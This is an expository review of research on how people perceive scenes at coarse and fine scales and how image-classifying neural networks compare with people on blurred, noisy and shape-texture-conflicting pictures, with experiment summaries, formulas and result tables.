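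Some experiments show that the human brain extracts meaning from photographs quickly. Brand and Johnson cite an experiment by Thorpe and colleagues in which electrical activity over the frontal lobes differed after about 150 milliseconds depending on whether a photograph contained an animal. In another experiment, people shown two photographs moved their eyes towards the one containing an animal in as little as 120 to 130 milliseconds. Neither result shows that the early information consisted of low frequencies. Some researchers take this speed as evidence for a single forward sweep through the visual system, which would make feedback unnecessary for a first rough answer.

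The idea that feedback guides the analysis of detail has the least direct support. Peyrin and colleagues recorded people's brain responses to pairs of filtered pictures, with either the coarse or the fine one first. But as Musel and colleagues point out, each picture was shown for 100 milliseconds and followed by a gap of 400 milliseconds, long enough to process the first completely before the second appeared. An effect of the first picture on the second therefore shows that a coarse view can help with a later fine one, but not that the brain uses coarse information to guide its analysis of detail within a single glance.

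### Frequencies that matter at different moments

Most experiments on coarse-to-fine processing compare two orders, each with two to six steps. Wiesmann and colleagues object that people may simply adapt better to one order, and that they may use neither when they look at an ordinary picture. Researchers also disagree about what counts as coarse. The upper limit for "low" frequencies has ranged from 1.1 to 4 cycles per degree and the lower limit for "high" ones from 3.3 to 6, so two laboratories could classify the same pattern at 3.5 cycles per degree differently.

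The researchers instead randomized the order in which spatial frequencies appeared. Each of 90 students watched 800 films, each showing one greyscale photograph for a third of a second in 40 frames, while random spatial frequencies faded in and out at random moments. A program adjusted how much of the picture came through so that each student answered about 75% of trials correctly. The researchers then calculated whether showing a given frequency at a given moment made a correct answer more likely. If people generally use low frequencies first, low frequencies should help most at the start of the film and high ones later.

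The students followed a coarse-to-fine order in only one of the three tasks, and only in part. When 30 of them had to tell indoor from outdoor scenes, low frequencies helped at first, then higher ones, then low ones again towards the end. Another 30 distinguished mountains, forests, coasts and fields, and they relied on high frequencies early and low ones late, the reverse of coarse-to-fine. The remaining 30 distinguished offices, bathrooms, kitchens and bedrooms, and their correct answers depended on relatively high frequencies.

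Students watching films with randomly missing frequencies can't predict what will appear, so they may not behave as they would with a photograph. The calculation also shows only when information was useful, which may differ from when the two pathways delivered it. Wiesmann and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing the processing of frequencies, which depends on the speed of the pathways, from their use, which can change with the task. Low frequencies could therefore always arrive first even if people don't always use them to answer. The results do rule out a fixed rule for using them, but they fit the earlier work better than they first seem to, because Musel and colleagues had asked people to tell indoors from outdoors, and low frequencies helped early in that task here too.

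Scenes differ in where their useful information lies. In outdoor photographs the ground is generally below and the sky above, and Musel and colleagues note that this arrangement remains visible when many outdoor scenes are averaged together. Indoor photographs have tables, sofas and staircases in varied positions. A computer simulation by Mermillod, Guyader and Chauvin, cited by Musel and colleagues, classified cities and beaches better from low frequencies, but forests, mountains and indoor scenes better from high ones.

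Brain imaging challenges the importance of coarse layout more directly. Berman, Golomb and Walther (2017), in *Scene content is predominantly conveyed by high spatial frequencies*, scanned ten people while they looked at photographs of beaches, forests, cities and highways. The photographs were complete, restricted to frequencies below 17 cycles per image, or restricted to those above 136. The researchers trained a program to identify the kind of scene from the pattern of activity in a brain region, then tested it on scans not used in training. In the parahippocampal place area, a region that responds more strongly to scenes than to faces or objects, the program was significantly more accurate with the high-frequency pictures than with the low-frequency ones, and just as accurate with high frequencies alone as with complete photographs. Using activity from the front half of the region, it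 could identify the kind of scene only from high frequencies, while activity from the back half allowed it to do so from either.

The low-frequency pictures in that experiment kept about as much detail as a 224-pixel image does after a blur of σ = 2.5. The brain's scene areas distinguished these pictures less well than ones that looked like line drawings, which needs explaining if those areas work mainly from the blurry layout. Two features of the design limit what this result shows about coarse-to-fine processing. Each picture stayed on the screen for 800 milliseconds and the scanner took a reading every two seconds, far too slow to show which frequencies the brain processed first. Berman and colleagues also gave all versions the same contrast, which makes the comparison fair, but in an ordinary photograph fine detail is much fainter than coarse structure. Their result establishes that fine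 detail can convey the type of scene, but it leaves open whether an early coarse guess forms somewhere else in the brain.

Coarse-to-fine processing describes reasonably well how people usually tell indoors from outdoors, but not how they tell a kitchen from an office. The hybrid experiments also make a fixed order unlikely, since six pictures were enough to change which scale people based their answers on.

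### How few pixels are enough

In *How many pixels make an image?*, Torralba (2009) investigated how much detail people need when they can instead look for as long as they like. He shrank photographs to between 4 by 4 and 128 by 128 pixels and then enlarged them smoothly. Enlarging doesn't restore the lost detail, so the viewer sees a large, blurred picture, and the smoothing avoids distracting square blocks.

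Even at 4 by 4 pixels, people often did better than chance at identifying the type of scene. At 16 by 16, the size of the icon in a browser tab, they correctly identified about 75% of outdoor scenes, but they needed more pixels to do as well on indoor scenes. At 32 by 32 pixels in colour, they identified about 82% of all scenes. Colour is probably one reason outdoor scenes were easier, since green suggests a forest and blue above beige suggests a beach, while a kitchen and an office can both be white.

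Torralba, Fergus and Freeman (2008), in *80 million tiny images*, tested how much colour helps people recognise 15 types of scene, from bedrooms to mountains. Six people saw colour photographs at five sizes, with no time limit, and six others saw them in grey. In colour, accuracy at 32 by 32 pixels was only 7% below accuracy at 256 by 256, although the small version has one sixty-fourth of the pixels. In grey, people needed about 64 by 64 pixels for similar accuracy. Below these sizes accuracy fell quickly. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, one per pixel for each of red, green and blue, and a grey one of 64 by 64 has 4,096. Colour seems to make up for a good part of the missing detail, which matters when experiments on blur use grey photographs, as most of those on timing did.

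A picture 32 pixels wide contains no frequencies above 16 cycles per image, so these viewers had roughly as much information as someone looking at a 224-pixel photograph with a blur of σ = 2.5. That seems hard to reconcile with the importance of detail for indoor scenes. Experiments reviewed by Wiesmann and colleagues found that people who categorise scenes quickly use frequencies of 13 to 15 cycles per image for outdoor types but 24 to 32 for indoor ones. The formula for Gaussian blur gives 58 to 66% of the amplitude remaining in the outdoor range at σ = 2.5, but only 8 to 24% in the indoor range. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has no real content in the indoor range.

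This is probably because people can use more spatial frequencies than the ones they rely on when they see a scene briefly. With colour and unlimited viewing time, they can infer from the remaining blobs what they would otherwise have learned from the edges. Recognition of indoor scenes still declines first as resolution falls. An average over all scenes therefore overstates people's tolerance of blur for kitchens and offices and understates it for coasts and forests.

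People also did well at finding particular objects. Torralba and colleagues shrank photographs from PASCAL, a public contest for recognition programs, until the shorter side was 32 pixels. Four people each looked at 200 to 400 of these and said whether there was a car in the picture. They missed about 10% of the cars, but still did better than the best programs in the 2006 contest, which were given the full-size photographs.

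### Objects that only the scene identifies

Torralba also had people name the objects in the tiny scenes and mark where they were. At 32 by 32 pixels, they could report four to five objects per scene with 80% accuracy. One viewer correctly marked a sink that covered about eight pixels by four. Shown alone, such a patch is a pale smudge that could be almost anything. Torralba and colleagues found that the smallest objects in their own pictures were similarly ambiguous in isolation, and concluded that people recognise them "almost entirely based on context".

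Odds make it easier to see how context does this. Suppose a pale patch fits a sink and a pillow equally well, so the odds from the patch alone are one to one. Suppose also that in bathrooms, a pale patch at that height is a sink 50 times as often as a pillow. Multiplying the two gives odds of 50 to one in favour of the sink, though the patch is no clearer. In a bedroom, the same patch would probably be a pillow.

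This seems circular, because nobody had told the viewers that they were looking at a bathroom. They had to identify the room from the same coarse image in which they couldn't have recognised any single object by itself. The circularity could be avoided if both judgements develop together. A pale patch is weak evidence for a bathroom, and so are a bright rectangle above it and a long white shape along the wall, but few other rooms have all three in that arrangement. Once a bathroom becomes the most probable room, each patch becomes easier to interpret, which makes the bathroom more probable still. Bar's model is similar, in that early guesses about object and scene limit each other. Torralba's results fit such a process but don't show that the brain carries it out, or in what order.

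Identifying objects by context works because most sinks are in bathrooms, so it should fail for objects in unusual places. Navon's students made this kind of error when they recognised a clock but not the Greek letters on its face. The 80% describes only the objects that people reported, and someone who has recognised a bathroom could guess that there is a sink in a likely place and often be right. It is therefore better evidence that people understand the scene than that they can make out each object in it.

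### What gist leaves out

Such pictures, or a single glance at a sharp one, give a viewer what psychologists call the gist of a scene: its category, its rough layout and a few of its objects. Perceiving gist is fast but not fully automatic. Brand and Johnson cite experiments by Cohen and colleagues in which people categorised scenes while following several moving objects or searching a rapid stream of images. People became worse at categorising the scenes if the other task was demanding enough. Earlier experiments probably seemed to show that gist needs no attention because their other tasks were too easy.

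The clearest loss is detail in small objects. In a picture 32 pixels wide, a pedestrian who takes up a thirtieth of the width is about one pixel wide. That may be enough to show that something is there, and if it is on a pavement, the viewer may well guess correctly that it is a person. But the viewer can't see whether the person is facing the road or holding a child's hand. Torralba and colleagues warn that low-resolution pictures are not enough for every visual task, and note that their experiments covered only recognition.

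Text becomes unreadable even sooner relative to its size, because a letter consists of several strokes with gaps between them. The smallest readable fonts on low-resolution displays have capitals about five pixels tall. In a picture 32 pixels high, a letter that tall would take up about a sixth of the height, far more than the lettering on most shops or street signs. A viewer can guess the word on a red octagonal sign at a junction from context, since nearly all such signs in a given country have the same word, but can't guess the name of the street that way.

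Finer categories often need finer detail too, but not always. Oliva and Schyns give the example of a photograph that coarse information identifies as a city, while identifying it as New York may require finer detail. The same applies to objects that share an overall shape, because the marks that distinguish them are often small. Schyns and Oliva also made hybrids from faces. Musel and colleagues report that people who viewed these used mainly high frequencies to decide whether a face had any expression, but low ones to decide which emotion it showed.

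## The first blur tests of image classifiers

When researchers began testing neural networks on blurred photographs, the best networks had just overtaken people on sharp ones. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, cite a top-5 error rate on ImageNet of 5.1% for people and 3.57% for ResNet, a convolutional network from 2015. Between 2016 and 2019, several groups found that people were still much more accurate than networks on blurred photographs.

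### Four networks and a Persian cat

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, took ten photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and made degraded copies of all 10,000. Some copies were blurred with a Gaussian filter with σ between 1 and 9 pixels, and others had noise, lower contrast or heavy file compression. Four convolutional networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs then classified the copies. The networks ranged from a version of AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet contest in 2012 with five convolutional layers, to the much deeper VGG-16 and GoogLeNet.

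Even moderate blur considerably reduced the accuracy of all four networks, though VGG-16 held up best. Noise was also especially harmful, but the networks tolerated some other differences from their training photographs well. JPEG compression, for example, did little harm until the quality setting fell below 10 out of 100.

The paper's main example is a photograph that VGG-16 correctly labeled "Persian cat". After a blur of σ = 2, the network labeled it "toy poodle". In an image 224 pixels wide, that blur halves the amplitude at 21 cycles per image, which is finer detail than a 32-pixel thumbnail can hold. Vasiljevic and colleagues provided broader evidence by testing VGG-16 on the whole ImageNet validation set at two of the same σ values. With the photographs shrunk to 256 pixels, top-5 accuracy was 62% at σ = 4 and 17% at σ = 8. These blurs halve the amplitude at 18 and 9 cycles, respectively,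 across the shorter side of the photographs.

To see what goes wrong inside the network, Dodge and Karam compared VGG-16's responses to the sharp and the blurred cat. Blur changed the responses of the first convolutional layer only slightly, but those of the last layer a great deal. A slightly blurred edge still produces a response in the first layer, though a weaker one, and Dodge and Karam concluded that such small changes add up over the 13 layers.

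Vasiljevic and colleagues made a similar comparison with a stronger blur and found differences in every layer they examined, including the early ones. Their measure recorded only whether each response was positive or zero, so losing a faint response counted as much as losing a strong one. This may explain why the two groups disagreed. Each group illustrated the effect with a single picture, which is weak evidence about where in the network the damage begins.

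### How much further training recovered

Besides Gaussian blur, Vasiljevic and colleagues tested defocus, straight-line motion and camera shake along random paths. The extra training described earlier was one of several versions, each with a different mixture of photographs. These are the top-5 accuracies, in percent, with the columns after the first showing what the extra training contained:

| Test photographs | No extra training | Sharp and radius 4 | Sharp and radius 2 to 8 | Sharp and camera shake | Radius 8 only |
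|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 91.4 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 16.1 |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 81.5 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 87.8 | 67.0 |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0 | 66.9 | 87.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 73.2 | 80.8 | 88.8 | 60.5 |
| Horizontal motion, 8 pixels | 83.3 | 81.1 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 28.0 |

Training on the mixture with radii from 2 to 8, which recovered most of the loss at radius 8, lowered accuracy on sharp photographs by only 0.3 points. Part of the benefit carried over to types of blur not used in training. The mixture recovered 12 of the 22 points lost to camera shake, but slightly lowered accuracy under horizontal motion, probably because motion blur weakens detail in only one direction. Training on camera shake carried over best to other types of blur, probably because the random paths ran in many directions.

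In the last column, a network trained only on heavily blurred photographs scored 88% on them and 16% on sharp ones. A sharp photograph contains everything in its blurred version and more, so missing information can't explain this failure. The network fails because the test pictures don't resemble its training pictures, which can also happen when a network trained on sharp photographs is tested on blurred ones.

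Vasiljevic and colleagues also tried deblurring the photographs instead of training the network further. When they gave a deblurring program the exact shape of the blur, the original VGG-16 scored 87% on the deblurred radius-8 photographs, about the same as the network with extra training scored on the blurred ones. Deblurring took around four minutes per photograph, and outside an experiment nobody knows the exact shape of the blur.

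The first layers of the retrained network still responded differently to sharp and blurred versions of a picture, and only the last layers gave similar responses to both.

Extra training helped less when the task was to mark the outline of each object. The standard score, the overlap between the marked and true regions, fell from 70% on sharp photographs to 23% at a blur radius of 8, and extra training raised it only to 43%. Blur smears an object's boundary into the background, so it removes much of the information needed for this task.

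### People and networks on the same pictures

Dodge and Karam tested people in 2017, which none of these tests had done. They recruited 15 participants online and used photographs of ten dog breeds, including Eskimo dogs, basenjis and miniature poodles. Participants first looked through 25 sharp examples of each breed. They could consult the examples again while answering, and there was no time limit. They averaged 93% on sharp test photographs, after the researchers excluded one person who scored 8%.

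Each photograph first appeared at the strongest of five blur levels, σ = 10. If the answer was wrong, the photograph came back later with less blur, down to σ = 2 and finally the sharp original. A correct answer also counted as correct at all weaker levels. The researchers tested VGG-16, ResNet and a version of Google's Inception network in the same way, both before and after extra training on blurred dogs. People and networks did about equally well on sharp photographs, but people were much more accurate on blurred ones. The extra training helped the networks, but they stayed well behind.

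The procedure slightly favours people. A photograph came back only after a wrong answer, so an attentive participant could rule out any breed they had already chosen for it, which a network can't do. Someone who guessed every time and never repeated a guess would score 10% at σ = 10 but 50% by σ = 2. This advantage doesn't affect the results at the strongest blur, where everyone had only one attempt.

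Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, ran a more controlled comparison in a laboratory. They grouped narrow ImageNet categories into 16 broad ones, such as dog, car, chair and oven. Observers saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 200, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. For the networks, the researchers added up the probabilities of the narrow categories within each broad one and took the broad category with the largest total as the answer. People and networks had the same 16 options, so random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.

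Six people took the blur test, and each saw 1,280 grey photographs divided equally between eight levels of blur, from none to σ = 40. The photographs were 224 pixels wide, so the spatial frequency at which the blur halves amplitude falls from 42 cycles per image at σ = 1 to 14 at σ = 3 and 4 at σ = 10. At σ = 40 it is about one cycle per image, which leaves little more than a vague difference between the two sides of the picture.

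People were more accurate than VGG-19, GoogLeNet and the much deeper ResNet-152. They had a small lead when contrast was reduced, a larger one when the pictures were blurred, and almost no lead when the only change was from colour to grey. As the pictures got worse, people continued to spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, while the networks increasingly gave the same few answers. Dodge and Karam had also found that networks without extra training put heavily distorted pictures of dogs mostly into one or two breeds.

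Geirhos and colleagues then trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on distorted photographs, with one distortion per network. Each network beat people by a wide margin on its own distortion, including blur. This seems to contradict the result with dogs, perhaps because Dodge and Karam had only 250 photographs for their extra training, whereas Geirhos and colleagues had about a fifth of ImageNet. The people in the laboratory also saw each picture only briefly.

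Tolerance of one distortion rarely carried over to another. A network trained to handle salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance when every pixel was randomly lightened or darkened, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. Training on eight distortions at once didn't solve the problem. Accuracy on a type of noise left out of the training was only 11 to 14%, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it.

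The observers in 2018 each saw a different random selection of photographs, so their answers were enough to compare average accuracy but not to find out whether people and networks fail on the same pictures. For *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues therefore collected new answers for all twelve distortions, showing the same images to several people. They added five other image sets, including sketches and silhouettes, and released everything as the model-vs-human benchmark, which contains 85,120 answers from 90 people.

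One of the benchmark's measures is error consistency. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of pictures, in the sense of both being right or both being wrong, even if they never miss the same one. Error consistency corrects for this with the formula

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

where o is the share of pictures on which they agree and e is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. In this example e is 0.905. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures. By 2021 the best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the 17 sets, but they still tended to fail on different pictures.

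### ImageNet-C

By 2018, results on blur were hard to compare because each group had used its own blurs, image sizes and photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a standard test, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation photographs. Four are blurs: defocus, motion, zoom and frosted glass. Gaussian blur is in a separate set that researchers can use while developing a method, and the rules discourage training on the 15 test corruptions.

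These blur settings come from an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code in the software library yamle. The defocus disk has a radius of 3, 4, 6, 8 or 10 pixels, equivalent to a Gaussian blur with a σ of 1.5 to 5 pixels. In a 224-pixel image, the smallest disk halves the amplitude at 28 cycles per image and the largest at 8. Zoom blur averages copies of the photograph enlarged by up to 10% at the lowest severity and up to 30% at the highest. Unlike the other blurs, frosted glass combines a light blur with random swaps of nearby pixels, so it scrambles fine detail as well as weakening it.

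Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors, summed over the five severities, by AlexNet's errors on the same pictures. The result is the Corruption Error, and lower is better. ResNet-50's Corruption Errors for blur range from 75 to 89%. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, give its actual error rates, and dividing these by the Corruption Errors gives approximate figures for AlexNet:

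| Blur | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 error | AlexNet's rise from sharp | ResNet-50's rise from sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 23.9% | – | – |
| Defocus | 81% | 61% | 38 points | 37 points |
| Frosted glass | 82% | 73% | 39 points | 49 points |
| Motion | 78% | 61% | 35 points | 37 points |
| Zoom | 80% | 64% | 37 points | 40 points |

ResNet-50 made fewer errors than AlexNet on blurred photographs, but only because it was much more accurate on sharp ones. Blur lowered both networks' accuracy by about the same number of points, and frosted glass lowered ResNet-50's more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same pattern over all 15 corruptions and concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks. However, some larger networks did better than their accuracy on sharp photographs would predict.

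The ImageNet-C paper called supposedly superhuman classifiers "decidedly subhuman". ImageNet-C has no human scores, so the evidence for the comparison with humans has to come from experiments like those with dogs and the 16 categories.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* tested whether artificial blur is a good guide to real blur, which often varies across a picture. It used 1,000 photographs that were blurred when taken. Networks that did better on four artificial blurs generally did better on these photographs too. ResNet-50 got 59% of the photographs wrong, compared with an average of 65% for the artificial blurs.

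### How fair the comparison was

People see blur all their lives, because anything much nearer or farther than the point they are focusing on is out of focus, and many spend part of each day without their glasses. The networks had trained on photographs that someone had judged good enough to share. Dodge and Karam acknowledged that this difference gave their participants an advantage. For a blur known in advance, it probably explains most of the gap between people and networks, since three epochs of extra training recovered most of the accuracy VGG-16 had lost, and networks trained from scratch on blur outperformed people.

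Experience doesn't so easily explain why people cope with distortions they have never seen. Geirhos and colleagues tested pictures scrambled by a program called the eidolon toolbox. The pictures look like nothing in daily life, but people still recognized them much more accurately than networks that hadn't trained on them. It is harder to say whether people would cope equally well with an unfamiliar kind of blur, because it would be difficult to find anyone who had never seen blur.

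The number of categories also affects the error rate. A network that mistakes a Persian cat for a Siamese makes an error when there are 1,000 narrow categories but not when there are 16 broad ones. Results on all of ImageNet, including those for ImageNet-C, therefore exaggerate how often blur makes a network mistake one ordinary kind of object for another. This can't explain the gap between people and networks, because both chose from the same categories in the two direct comparisons. People also did better when the categories were narrow, as with ten breeds of dog.

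Adding up probabilities may have put the networks at some disadvantage in the 16-category test. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a network that spreads its probability evenly over the narrow categories will answer "dog". But Geirhos and colleagues found that the number of narrow categories did not fully explain the networks' most common answers. Under strong noise, for example, ResNet-152 nearly always answered "bottle".

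Other features of the laboratory test favoured the networks. The 200-millisecond exposure and the noise pattern were meant to limit people to something like a network's single pass through the picture. The photographs also came from ImageNet's training set, so the three ready-made networks had already been trained on the sharp originals with their correct labels. Without these advantages, the networks would probably have been further behind people.

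The short exposure may also have reduced the effect of blur on people's performance. Wolff and colleagues note that human vision at 200 milliseconds already resembles a blur filter. A light blur therefore removes detail that the observers could hardly have used, while a network receives all the detail in a sharp photograph and can come to depend on it. The short exposure can't be the whole explanation, because people also did better than the networks in the dog experiment, where they could look for as long as they liked.

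A difference in training remains even when people and networks choose from the same 16 answers. The ready-made networks had learned to separate 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog, a task that rewards relying on fur and markings. Grouping their answers afterwards doesn't change which features they learned to use. Dodge and Karam had already suspected in 2016 that the networks relied on textures, which blur removes, but none of these experiments tested that directly.

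## Which parts of an image networks rely on

Blur removes fine texture before outlines, so a network that recognises objects by texture should fail at lower levels of blur than people do. Ordinary photographs can't show whether a network uses texture or outline, because a photograph of a cat contains both the cat's fur and its outline. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first removed the texture. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes of objects, and worse still on drawings of their edges. But these pictures look very different from training photographs, which alone might explain the failures. The researchers therefore made images that combine one object's shape with another's texture.

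### A cat with the skin of an elephant

The experiment started with 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of the 16 categories in the earlier blur test, and 48 photographs of textures. For an animal, the texture was a close-up of its skin or fur. For a manufactured object, it was often many of the same object, such as bottles side by side. All four networks tested recognised every original photograph.

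Style transfer then combined one photograph of each kind. This method adjusts the pixels of a new image step by step until a trained network's responses to it match those to the cat in where things are, and those to the elephant skin in which small features occur together, regardless of where. The result is a cat's outline in a picture covered with elephant skin. The full set has 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. The two categories are the same in 80 images and conflict in the other 1,200.

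Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on one of the 16 categories. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture, and told them that no answer was right or wrong. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either category:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

On images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, people chose the shape in 96% of the answers that matched either one. The figure was 43% for AlexNet, 31% for GoogLeNet, 22% for ResNet-50 and 17% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 gave an image of a cat with elephant skin a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant, and none of its three most probable categories was a cat. Ten other people, asked to ignore the shapes and report the textures, still gave many shape answers, much as Navon's students couldn't disregard the large letter.

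The size of the gap depends partly on how the images are made. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut silhouettes out of the texture photographs, and the networks' bias toward texture was weaker. They consider this result harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly separate in these images.

Networks probably rely on texture because it is enough to do well on the training task. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that classify an image using only small squares of it, without relating one square to another. With squares 9 pixels wide, a BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 70% on ImageNet, and with squares 33 pixels wide it reached 86%, compared with 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Once a network has learned to use the information in small squares, learning the overall shape reduces the training loss only a little further. Blur easily removes the information in squares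 this small, because it mixes neighbouring pixels.

### What shape bias leaves out

Shape bias excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so it does not measure accuracy. Suppose one network gives 90 shape answers, 10 texture answers and 1,100 answers that match neither on the 1,200 conflict images. Its shape bias is 0.90. A second network gives 600 shape answers, 400 texture answers and 200 others, for a shape bias of 0.60. The second network recognised the shape more than six times as often but has the lower score. A network's score can also rise because it gets worse at recognising textures. Wolff and colleagues, who point out that shape bias does not measure accuracy, report a shape bias of 0.60 for a large OpenCLIP model, a vision transformer trained on captioned pictures from the web.

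Shape also differs from low spatial frequency. A thin outline conveys shape, but blur can erase it. Geirhos and colleagues raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.22 to 0.81 by training it on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings. Its error rate on ImageNet-C's defocused photographs rose from 61% to about 72%, but its error rate on sharp photographs rose by 16 points, so blur itself did no extra damage. In the test with 16 categories, however, where the two networks were almost equally accurate on undistorted pictures, blur was the only distortion that the retrained network handled worse than the original. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network came to depend on sharp edges. Reliance on texture may well be part of why blur hurts networks, but training them to rely on shape instead doesn't necessarily help.

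### Noise in one frequency band at a time

Critical-band masking measures the role of spatial frequency more directly. An experimenter adds noise within a narrow band of frequencies and measures how strong it must be to impair recognition. If weak noise is enough, the observer relies on that band. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, used this method to test 14 people and 76 networks on 1,100 photographs from the same 16 categories. The photographs were grey and had 20% of their original contrast, so that strong noise would not push pixels beyond black or white.

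Each band of noise was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. The seven bands were centred at frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. People could look for as long as they liked. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%, then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven results. The observer's bandwidth is the width of this curve at half its height, measured in octaves.

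People had a bandwidth of 1.0 octave, from roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image. Earlier experiments had found similarly narrow bands for letters and stripes, but the result is more surprising for photographs, which contain objects and features of many sizes. The networks' bandwidths ranged from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to 6.0 for a version of ResNet-50. Subramanian and colleagues summarise this as two to four times the human width, although the widest band is nearly six times as wide. The highest frequency is about five times the lowest in a band of 2.3 octaves, and more than 60 times the lowest in a band of 6.0. Networks are therefore sensitive to noise both coarser and finer than the noise that affects people.

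These widths are approximate. The researchers used only four strengths of noise, each double the one before, so the measurements are coarse, and a curve fitted to seven of them can't be very precise. The human participants also took part online, so their distance from the screen could vary. From farther away, the eye would filter out some of the finest noise, while a network always receives all of it.

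The frequency band that people seem to rely on is hard to reconcile with their tolerance of blur. In a 224-pixel image, a blur of σ = 2.5 leaves 15% of the amplitude at 28 cycles per image and less than 0.1% at 56, which removes most of the band. Shrinking a picture to 32 by 32 pixels removes all of it, yet people still recognise most scenes at that size. Subramanian and colleagues note that adding noise and filtering the image give different results in people. One possible reason is that people switch to lower frequencies when their usual band is empty, but not when noise fills it. If so, the band that someone uses in a sharp photograph does not reliably predict how well they can do without it. A network with the same bandwidth as people might still fail on blurred pictures if it couldn't switch to lower frequencies as they do.

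Blur mostly removes information, whereas noise both hides information and can create false features that raise the network's score for some category. High sensitivity to fine noise therefore doesn't prove that a network needs fine detail to recognise an object.

Two results in Jang and Tong (2024), *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, suggest that standard convolutional networks rely on high spatial frequencies, which carry fine detail. Jang and Tong showed striped patterns to eight networks and recorded which frequencies produced the strongest response in each unit, the part of a layer that computes a single response. Units in the standard networks responded most to much higher frequencies than units in copies trained partly on blurred images. The standard networks were also very good at distinguishing objects in pictures containing only high frequencies,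 but when ten people saw such pictures during brain scans, the responses in their early visual areas were hard to tell apart.

Subramanian and colleagues also found that networks with narrower bands tended to have a stronger shape bias. Bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias between the networks. Bandwidth, the centre of the band and the peak sensitivity, all of which describe sensitivity to noise, together accounted for 51%. The comparison doesn't show which causes which, or whether some feature of training affects both.

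### Large shapes made of small ones

Navon's experiments measured response times, but a network takes the same number of steps for every picture. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, therefore measured distances instead. They combined seven shapes at the large level with the same seven at the small level to make 49 figures, such as a large circle of small squares. They then recorded the responses of every unit in a layer and calculated how far apart the responses to two figures were. The global advantage index compares the average distance between figures that differ only in their large shape with the average for figures that differ only in their small shapes:

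global advantage = (d_large − d_small) / (d_large + d_small)

If changing the large shape moves the responses by 6 units and changing the small ones moves them by 4, the index is 0.2. A negative index means that changing the small shapes moves the responses more. For people, the researchers inferred distance from the time it takes to find one figure among others, with a faster search meaning a greater distance. People showed a global advantage by this measure.

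VGG-16 showed a slight global advantage in its first layers but a strong local one in its later layers. None of the other four trained networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, had a global advantage in its last layer. A VGG-16 with random weights did, so training on object categories had apparently reversed the advantage. Jacob and colleagues speculate that the cause is ImageNet's many similar categories, such as dog breeds. Testing this would require training the same network on categories that are easy to tell apart.

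The result for the untrained network is easy to overinterpret. In another experiment, Jacob and colleagues found that one of this network's later layers responded almost identically to any two photographs, with a correlation of 0.98. The index compares two distances but doesn't depend on their overall size, so it can be clearly positive even when a network hardly distinguishes the figures. The large shape may also simply affect more of the picture, since it determines where all the small shapes are.

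The local advantage of the trained networks is more informative, and it was the same across five designs. The responses used for the final answer depend more on the small shapes, which blur removes first. But the experiment covers only part of what Navon found. It had no equivalent of the large letter's head start, and it didn't test whether a conflicting large shape interferes with identifying the small ones. In Kimchi's terms, it shows that these networks lack a global advantage, but it can't test global precedence.

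All five designs date from 2012 to 2015. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 models, including much newer ones, on a different kind of figure: pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. An image generator makes both pictures at once. It starts from noise and removes a little at each step, combining the correction that would make the first arrangement look more like a wolf with the one that would make the second look more like an elephant.

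A model scores a point only if it identifies both pictures, each from nine categories, so guessing succeeds about once in 81 attempts. Unlike shape bias, this score can't rise just because a model gets worse at recognising textures.

| Model | Training material | Accuracy on ImageNet | Both pictures correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | Labeled photographs | 61% | 6% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | Labeled photographs | 76% | 24% |
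| Vision transformer (SigLIP) | Photographs with captions | 75% | 78% |
| Vision transformer (DINOv2) | Photographs without labels | 84% | 61% |

ResNet-50 scored 17%, and the best models came close to people. The two transformers in the middle rows have the same basic design and similar accuracy on ImageNet, yet one identified both pictures in a pair three times as often as the other. The design therefore can't explain the difference, and training probably does. The published scores are consistent with a set of only 72 pairs, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between these two transformers is far larger.

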